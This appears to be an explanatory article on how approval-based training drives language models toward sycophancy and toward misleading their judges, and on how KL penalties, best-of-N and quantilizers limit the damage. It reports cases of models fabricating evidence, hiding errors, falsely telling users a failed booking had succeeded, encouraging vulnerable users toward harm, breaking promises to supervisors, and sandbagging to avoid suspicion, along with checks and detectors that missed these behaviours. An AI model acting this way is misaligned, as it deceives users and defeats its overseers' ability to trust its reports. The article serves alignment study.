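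The questions a developer asks her judges may therefore matter a good deal. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people rated an affirming model above a neutral one for emotional support, but their ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. An overall preference combines these judgments, so an approval signal based on it rewards the feeling of support along with the advice.

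*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compares ratings with measured accuracy. The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy first and stay respectful, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no such instructions. The researchers ran all four on published tests, then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version.

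| | Objective | Default | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated view on questions about language research (50% is neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Finds both sides of the same conflict in the right | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Answers correctly after repeated pressure from the user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
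| Answers general questions correctly, without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% |

All the versions did about equally well on general questions, so the instructions hadn't made the model less knowledgeable. But people rated the objective version lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version. By Shapira and colleagues' mechanism, training on ratings like these would move a model from objective towards default.

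Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. Users may stop giving higher ratings for agreement once a model is fairly agreeable, in which case training on their ratings might not make it much more sycophantic. But with only about 50 people for each version, the study could have missed a modest difference.

It also leaves the cause of the low ratings uncertain. Naveed and Fain didn't separate agreement from warmth, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. They measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ detectably. If more accurate feedback doesn't produce a better email, a developer has little benefit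 to weigh against the lower ratings.

In all these experiments, people rated conversations about their own views, conflicts or writing, so the findings apply most directly to feedback from users, such as thumbs-up ratings. A hired judge reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to want the stranger to be right, although she may still reward the kinder reply.

### What agreeable answers do to people

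The agreement that users prefer can also harm them. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, a single exchange with the affirming model left people about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants read replies to an imagined conflict. Making the replies sound warmer or more machine-like didn't change the effects, and neither did telling participants that a person had written them.

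Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models already in use and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On posts to a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. That is a large share, even though forum votes are a rough standard for right and wrong and, as Cheng and colleagues note in their preprint, probably reflect American norms. The Decoder describes one example from the study, in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o commended the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

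The effects of longer use are smaller. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned model every other day. Users of the affirming model consistently found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with them. Ratings given at the end of a conversation can't reflect an effect that takes three weeks to appear, so a reward model trained on them doesn't account for it.

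Sycophancy doesn't always change minds. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, participants changed their ratings of the policies about equally often whether they talked to the default or the objective version. The clearest difference was that participants became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default. Perhaps people hold their views on plastic bags less firmly than their views of a quarrel with a friend.

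### How sycophantic recent models are

Naveed and Fain's figures for the default version of GPT-5.4-mini are among the most recent, though the model is smaller and older than GPT-6.2 Astra. It agreed with users' stated opinions between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time on three sets of questions. Excluding ties, its feedback on a piece of work became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons when users said they really liked the work, but in only 2.2% when they said they really disliked it.

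Recent models may be doing better on some tests. *When the market asks no price* reports that earlier models tested on the ELEPHANT benchmark affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases, and that GPT-5.4-mini did so in about 25%. The two figures come from different models and studies, so they aren't a measured trend. They also cover only one kind of sycophancy. The mildly and strongly sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini both validated users 94% of the time, but the strong version affirmed both sides much more often. A developer who tracks only one kind of sycophancy could easily miss a change in another.

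A wrong answer isn't sycophantic if the model would have given it without the user stating a false belief. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* therefore asks each question twice, once plainly and once with a user's false belief attached. The difference in the number of errors measures how many the belief caused. For the client's letter, the developer would compare the replies when she says she can withdraw her money with the replies when she only asks whether she can.

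### Sycophancy without approval training

Using imitation alone would not necessarily avoid sycophancy, because pretrained models already show some of it. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Others got conflicting results. For example, one researcher repeated the test on OpenAI's base models and found them at most slightly sycophantic.

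Yao and colleagues argue that these studies measured two different behaviours. They tested 13 open models from five families, including each family's pretrained model and at least one later version. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the gap, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the suggested wrong answer, and the push, which is how much the claim reduces the gap. A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

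Suppose a pretrained model scores the correct answer 1 point above a wrong one, and a user's claim shifts the scores by 1.5 points toward the wrong answer. The model changes its answer. After further training, the gap is 6 points and the claim shifts the scores by 3, so the model keeps its answer even though the claim affects it twice as much. Counting changed answers would make the model seem less sycophantic, when it has only become firmer. That firmness also makes it less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user is right.

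Every pretrained model in the study gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this order. Across ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, the pretrained and released models agreed on the direction in 196 cases out of 200. Part of the effect seems to come from mention alone, since naming an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. Still, answers stated in human-written text turn out to be right in many cases, so some deference helps a model imitate that text.

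The second behaviour is abandoning an answer when the user objects to it. With one exception, the pretrained models that Yao and colleagues could test in conversation mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its pretrained model did. When the user instead named a different answer, the later versions switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12 to 52% when the user made the same claim before asking the question. Several gave up answers they had been almost certain of.

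This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most often at this stage, and training on judges' comparisons then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, such training made it worse. The difference fits Shapira and colleagues' theory that training on approval can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on what the ratings favour, although Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of the training was responsible. The example replies may also have come from models trained on approval, so the result does not prove that imitating people produces a model that gives in. The study mainly covered models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and took a single letter as the answer, so models that reason at length may behave differently.

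Dropping approval training would therefore not have made the Tülu model less sycophantic in conversation. To measure how her own ratings affect sycophancy, a developer has to test the model on the same questions before and after training on those ratings, and compare answers it was about equally confident in at both stages. If the model already gives in to objections before this training, she should first check how the assistant responds to objections in her demonstrations. Some researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward during approval training, but that would not change the demonstrations.

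## When approval training teaches a model to mislead its judges

Sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, but approval training can also go wrong when the judge has no opinion and wants only the truth. Suppose the client sends her friend's accounts and asks whether the restaurant makes a profit. The judge who rates the reply doesn't know the answer and has three minutes to find it. She may approve a wrong reply because it cites plausible figures and glosses over its weakest step. Training then makes such replies more common, and the model learns to make bad work look good or to find people who will accept it.

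### Wrong answers that judges approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with two models of about 7 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. They chose tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test the dataset had for the problem (about 34).

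Both models learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with a person's verdicts almost as well as another person's verdicts did (0.59 compared with 0.63).

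Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged the models' work from before and after this training. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| | Answers, reward learned from verdicts on similar answers | Answers, reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes | Programs, reward from two easy tests |
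|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of outputs people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of wrong outputs people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. In the first, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

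Before approval training, the model often supported its wrong answers with irrelevant evidence or changed sides halfway through an argument. Afterwards it stuck to one side, quoted the passage selectively and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the judge cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The model's programs also became harder to read, so the judges relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs now often passed those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written after training passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the tests in the dataset. The one written before training passed 58% of the dataset's tests, but its clear structure made its error easy to find.

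Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behaviour, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The runs on questions clearly used an approval signal. The programming run is a hybrid, because an automatic test supplied the reward, but the researchers had chosen that test to resemble a hurried person's checks, and the programs it favoured fooled real people.

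### Judges who see only part of the work

Most people take about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so judges with three minutes had to guess at much of the passage. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what training does when a judge sees only part of what the model did, such as a log of its actions. Their judge knows what she wants and rates the value she expects, given what probably happened. With enough of her ratings, a reward model learns this expected value instead of the true value.

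Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates a policy's results, counting zero when she doesn't overestimate them, and let E⁻ be the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

average rating = average true value + E⁺ − E⁻

If the policy with the highest average rating differs in both rating and value from the policy that is truly best, it has a higher rating and a lower true value, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that the judge overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which they call overjustification, or both. Overjustification is also harmful, because the model sacrifices quality to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

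In one example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver and can either stop or try to install a second package that depends on it. The judge sees only the log. Success is worth 11, stopping is worth 1, and a failure that shows up in the log is worth −4. Suppose a failure is worth −5 if the assistant has suppressed the error message, and that the installation succeeds half the time. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it stopped, so she rates that log 0.4.

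| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Tries to install the package and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install the package and hides any error | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. Making the judge slightly more suspicious wouldn't help, because she would rate a silent log below a visible failure only if she were over 83% sure that the silence hid a failure. But a judge that suspicious would also mark the assistant down for a silent log when it was right to stop because success was too unlikely. Training would then push it to attempt the installation anyway so that it had something to show her.

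The theorem gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and a real training run may never find the top-rated policy. The result also depends on the judge not knowing how the policy behaves. If she knew exactly how often this assistant hid errors, and reasoned perfectly, her average rating would be correct. Lang and colleagues had human judges in mind, but the argument applies equally to a model that rates outputs without seeing everything that led to them.

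### Finding the users who can be swayed

Hired judges are usually anonymous, so a model can learn only what works on judges in general, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how a model trained on approval uses that information. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, not from real people.

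In one setting, a user wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error she couldn't see. The model learned to tell her the booking had gone through, or to talk her out of the trip. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they felt drawn to drugs, violence or theft, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in both settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

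Few real people would reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2% of users responding that way and the rest preferring sound advice. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable 2% and to advise nearly everyone else properly. It identified the vulnerable users from character traits in the background information it received, such as being gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The effect persisted when no users were described as gullible.

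Exploiting even such a small group raises the model's ratings because the model can respond differently to different users. Encouraging a vulnerable user doesn't lower its ratings from other users, so the highest-scoring policy exploits her whether she is one user in two or one in fifty. Her rarity mainly affects how long it takes for training to produce behaviour that works on her. Real users' ratings also helped shape the April 2025 GPT-4o update, but sycophancy towards everyone would explain that case just as well as the targeting of vulnerable users.

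### Learning what the grader wants

Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns automated graders. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems with their work. A model may do this out of habits that happened to earn reward. It may also do it by working out what its grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking.

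Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They took models from several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of the model from a given stage on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described AI systems acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

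Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and received a coding task that it couldn't finish without the tool. At an early stage of the run, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late model had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the new belief mainly affected the copy that expected the grader to reward honesty. That copy usually kept its promise, even though the leadership in its documents wanted the task finished.

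The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as training went on. Its choices changed much less when those other parties disagreed with each other.

The judge in these documents was an automated code grader, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat a human judge. It also covers only one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the effect did not replicate. This counterexample is useful but not decisive, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times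 to get reliable results, and they warn that a poor set-up could produce a negative result on a new model.

Evidence on reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a reward, is similarly mixed. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to cheat on coding problems unless explicitly asked to look for ways to cheat. GPT-OSS models generalised cheating from one problem to another much more readily. So the tendency seems to vary a good deal between models.

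Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its reasoning is close to the covariance formula for sycophancy. In the toy model of *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the change in a trait at each training step exactly equals its covariance with selection. A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur alongside something that is.

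Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. To see why, suppose training reinforces successful strategies 1,000 times, and each reinforcement multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.01. If every success comes from the same task, the odds of a trick that works only there and of a general habit of working out what the grader wants can both grow about 21,000-fold. If the successes are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task's trick gets ten reinforcements and its odds grow by about 10%, while those of the general habit can still grow 21,000-fold. The habit could then overtake every trick even if it started out 10,000 times rarer than any of them. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with another toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is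 varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

However, sincerely trying to do what the user wants also works on many tasks. Where graders reward exactly that, a sincere model and a reward-seeking one earn the same reward, so a variety of tasks favors neither. Reward-seeking earns more only on tasks where the grader's standard differs from the user's. The same should apply to human judges, since knowing what a scorer wants helps whoever the scorer is. But so far this reasoning rests on mathematics and on training with automated rewards, not on experiments with human judges.

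### Whether weak models can fool their judges

Christiano's rule recommends approval for weak reasoners because they are unlikely to fool the user. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment would not usually count as strong persuaders. Even Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly 60 times larger, won only about half of its formal debates against people. Yet judges approved many of the small models' wrong answers before approval training, and many more afterwards.

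Selection by the judges can explain this increase, even if the model can't detect its own errors. Suppose the advice model can't answer a question about the accounts, and 90% of its wrong replies are clumsy while 10% are polished. Judges approve 40% of the clumsy replies and 80% of the polished ones. If the reward is the chance of approval, training with an optimisation strength of β = 10 raises the share of polished replies from 10% to 86%, and the share of wrong replies that judges approve from 44% to 74%. The model only has to produce a polished reply occasionally for training to make such replies more common, because judges approve them more often.

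The problem can be even worse where a model is weak. A model that knows the answer can improve its score by giving it clearly, but one that doesn't can only make its reply look better. Wen and colleagues' models could have become somewhat more accurate, as training on correctness showed, but training on approval barely improved their accuracy.

The written reasoning of Williams and colleagues' models also fits an explanation by selection. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading her situation. It seems to have learned the justifications along with the behaviour. In the exceptions, the model wrote openly about manipulating the user. Written reasoning also doesn't always accurately reflect how a model reaches its reply.

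The first half of Christiano's rule therefore works if "weak" means unable to get mistakes past a particular judge in the time she has, but not if it means low in general ability. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their judges' skill or time limits, so a developer can't use their results to work out how much longer her own judges would need. Testing the base policy once isn't enough either, because approval training can teach a model to fool judges who used to catch its mistakes.

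### When the misled judges also do the checking

Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so they could see that their judges were getting worse. A developer without one often has to measure progress with the same kind of judgments she used for training. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and judges approve 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. After training, half the answers are still right and judges still approve 70% of those, but they now approve 65% of the wrong ones, so the overall rate rises to 67.5%. If the developer assumes that her judges are as reliable as before, she will conclude that the model is now right 92% of the time.

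A developer who reads some of the answers herself may still be misled, since the arguments that mislead her judges can mislead her too. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. An earlier version had picked out flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them on cue. The detector did little better than chance on the model trained with approval. Perhaps a model that has only become better at making plausible mistakes has no internal sign that they are mistakes.

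Standard tests can also miss the problem. Williams and colleagues tested their manipulative models on public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, and the scores often barely changed. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Random checks of real conversations aren't much more reliable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and even when it includes one, the checker still has to recognise what is wrong. The model judges in the study could spot open encouragement of drug use but often missed subtler steering, such as talking someone out of a booking.

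Reward-seeking makes checking even harder, because a model may treat the check as another grader to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to change their models' beliefs partly because models can recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 saw conflicting preferences from a grader and from users, took the conflict for a test and wrote the code the users wanted. That answer doesn't show what the model would do if it didn't think it was being tested.

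Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its written reasoning revealed this. But when Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A model can be aware of a grader without deceiving it, but a checker who could read only the model's reasoning couldn't have told whether it was also deceiving the grader.

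## Holding an approval-trained model close to an imitated one

Developers commonly limit the damage that approval training can do by starting with a base policy that imitates people and keeping the trained policy close to it. They hope that if the base policy hardly ever gives ruinous advice, a policy close to it will hardly ever do so either. Whether this works depends on how they measure closeness and how well the base policy imitates those people.

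### Three ways to stay close

The usual method is the KL penalty described earlier, with weight 1/β. A developer can instead set a KL budget, which is a maximum divergence, in nats, of the new policy from the imitated one.

Best-of-N stays close without a penalty, because it can only choose among outputs that the base policy wrote. Its distance from the base policy obeys

KL(best-of-N || π_base) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

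which is about 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact if the base policy almost never writes the same thing twice, but it can be far too high if there are few possible outputs. With the two replies to the restaurant letter, where the base policy flatters 20% of the time, best-of-16 flatters 97% of the time and is 1.4 nats away. No value of N can take it beyond 1.61 nats, while the formula keeps growing.

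Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the third method, the quantilizer. It ranks the outputs of a base distribution by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it draws from the top 1% of the letters an adviser might write and keeps their relative probabilities, so no letter becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm from using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that from using the base distribution, and that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better.

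Suppose each letter an adviser writes has a one-in-a-million chance of telling a client to forge her accounts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that works from the adviser's distribution gives this advice at most once in 10,000 letters, even if the reward model ranks it above everything else. Best-of-100 has the same limit, because a bad letter can be chosen only if it is among the 100 drafts.

A KL budget gives a much weaker guarantee because KL divergence is an average. If a policy gives the bad advice with probability a, and the base policy gives it with probability p, the cheapest way to do this costs

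KL = a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

With *p* at one in a million, a budget of 1.8 nats allows *a* to reach about 16%. Best-of-16 has the same budget but can give the advice at most 16 times in a million. A policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward also has a worst-case limit if rewards are bounded. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can make an output at most e^β times as likely, which is 55 times at β = 4 but about ten trillion times at β = 30.

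All these limits are relative to the base policy, which in practice is an imitator with errors of its own. Suppose it gives the forgery advice once in 10,000 letters, while the adviser gives it once in a million. The developer would probably not notice, since a sample of 1,000 letters has a 90% chance of containing no such advice. The quantilizer can then give it as often as once in 100 letters, which is 10,000 times the adviser's rate, though the developer thought she had limited it to 100 times.

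Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One problem is that the increases in probability multiply across steps. If a harmful plan takes two steps, each with a one-in-1,000 chance under the base distribution, the whole plan has a one-in-a-million chance. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 can raise each step's chance to one in ten, and the whole plan's to one in 100. It would have to quantilize over complete plans to keep the original guarantee.

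None of the three methods does much to prevent a fault that is common in the base policy. If a fifth of the base policy's letters flatter the client and the reward model scores those letters above the rest, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 will produce only flattering letters. Raising the probability of a fault from p to 1 requires ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence from the base policy, which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million harm but only 1.6 for flattery.

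### When the score rises and quality falls

A limit can still be useful if a little approval training improves the model and a lot makes it worse. The weaker advice model from earlier, which begins with 60% nonsense, 32% candid replies and 8% flattery, behaves this way:

| Optimisation strength β | Distance from base policy (nats) | Average score from reward model | Candid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
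| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 55% |
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.73 | 35% |
| 30 | 2.46 | 0.80 | 1% |

The score rises all the way down the table, but the share of candid replies peaks at around half a nat. This pattern is called overoptimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

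With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

best-of-N: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at 4 nats and is back where it started at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Proxies with more parameters or more data generally led to better gold scores.

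In these experiments, the KL penalty stopped the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it, so a developer could have got the same result by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to achieve a similar improvement, so a developer who tests a KL budget with one method learns little about what budget would suit the other.

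Flattery and time pressure could not affect the gold model, so the curves show only how a proxy departs from its judge, not the judge's own mistakes.

Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of direct alignment algorithms, even though these train a policy on judges' comparisons with no separate reward model to serve as the proxy. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove the decline.

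How large a budget is safe also depends on how much the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that

gain in true quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much true quality varies between replies, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit and may only let the policy exploit the proxy's errors more. Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies increasing the budget by only about 2.3 nats.

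Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M, and this curve explained 95 to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain ln M fitted about as well. They only selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model, and did not use human ratings or train any policies. Still, the result gives developers a reason not to assume that a large set of ratings makes strong optimisation safe.

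### Where the penalty fails

The distribution of the reward model's errors matters as well as their average size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose the base policy has a 1/x² chance of writing a reply that scores above x, and the highest scores are all mistakes. It then has a one in 100 million chance of writing a reply that scores above 10,000. A policy that writes such replies once in 1,000 times gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only about 0.01 nats. It could gain as much with even less divergence by using rarer replies with higher scores. In the limit, reward grows without bound and the KL divergence shrinks to zero, but the policy is no more useful than the base policy.

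If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimisation works much better. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can then raise true quality as far as one likes, provided quality has no upper limit. The two open reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed. When they searched for text that one of these models would score very highly, they found only text so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would move a model over 13 nats from the imitated one, for almost no gain in reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality. A bounded reward avoids the heavy-tail problem, though it doesn't stop a model from flattering.

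A KL penalty can fail even when the reward is accurate. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Its training reward kept rising, but its score on separate competition problems eventually began to fall. They resumed training from the best version, adding a KL penalty for moving away from it. Penalty coefficients of 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but also prevented the model from improving.

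Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence. KL(π || π_base) heavily penalises a policy for producing outputs that are rare under the base policy, but hardly penalises it for dropping common ones. If the base policy solves a problem in ten equally common ways, a policy that keeps one of them is only 2.3 nats away. Their method adds correct solutions from the earlier model to the training data so that the new model keeps producing them. This experiment used outcome reward, but approval training with the same penalty can narrow a model in the same way. For example, an advice model could drop every style of letter except the one its judges like best.

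### Close to the copy but far from the person

The developer wants the final policy to stay close to the adviser, but she can measure only its distance from an imitation of the adviser. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this measurement may be a poor guide to how close the policy is to the adviser. Cohen and Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote the defence of pure imitation discussed earlier, and the paper helps explain why they did not extend that defence to imitators with reinforcement learning added.

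KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third but far from each other. Suppose the adviser never tells clients to forge accounts, but her imitator does so once in 1,000 letters. The divergence of the adviser from the imitator, which imitation training minimises, is only 0.001 nats. A final policy identical to the imitator is zero nats from it but infinitely far from the adviser, because it sometimes does what she never does. If approval training then raises the forgery rate to one in ten, the developer measures a distance of only 0.37 nats from the imitator.

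Their main theorem makes the problem look worse. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. An explanation that takes L bits to write as a program starts with a weight of 2^(−L). Then:

1. Take any explanation of how the adviser behaves. There is another that agrees with it until some new kind of event happens, such as the first letter from a client on the Moon, and after that does whatever earns the most reward.
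2. The second explanation needs a somewhat longer program, because it must also describe the event, the reward and a search for high-reward actions. Call the extra length Δ bits.
3. The event has never happened, so the training data fit both explanations equally well. The second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives some probability to reward-maximising behaviour, even if no adviser would ever behave that way.
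5. A trained agent can switch to that behaviour for a total cost of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. It pays this cost once, however long it goes on maximising reward.

If Δ were 30 bits, the agent would need a budget of about 21 nats. More demonstrations would hardly help, because they don't rule out explanations that differ only in situations nobody has encountered. They only make it harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened yet, and this difficulty grows extraordinarily slowly, as Cohen and colleagues prove. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

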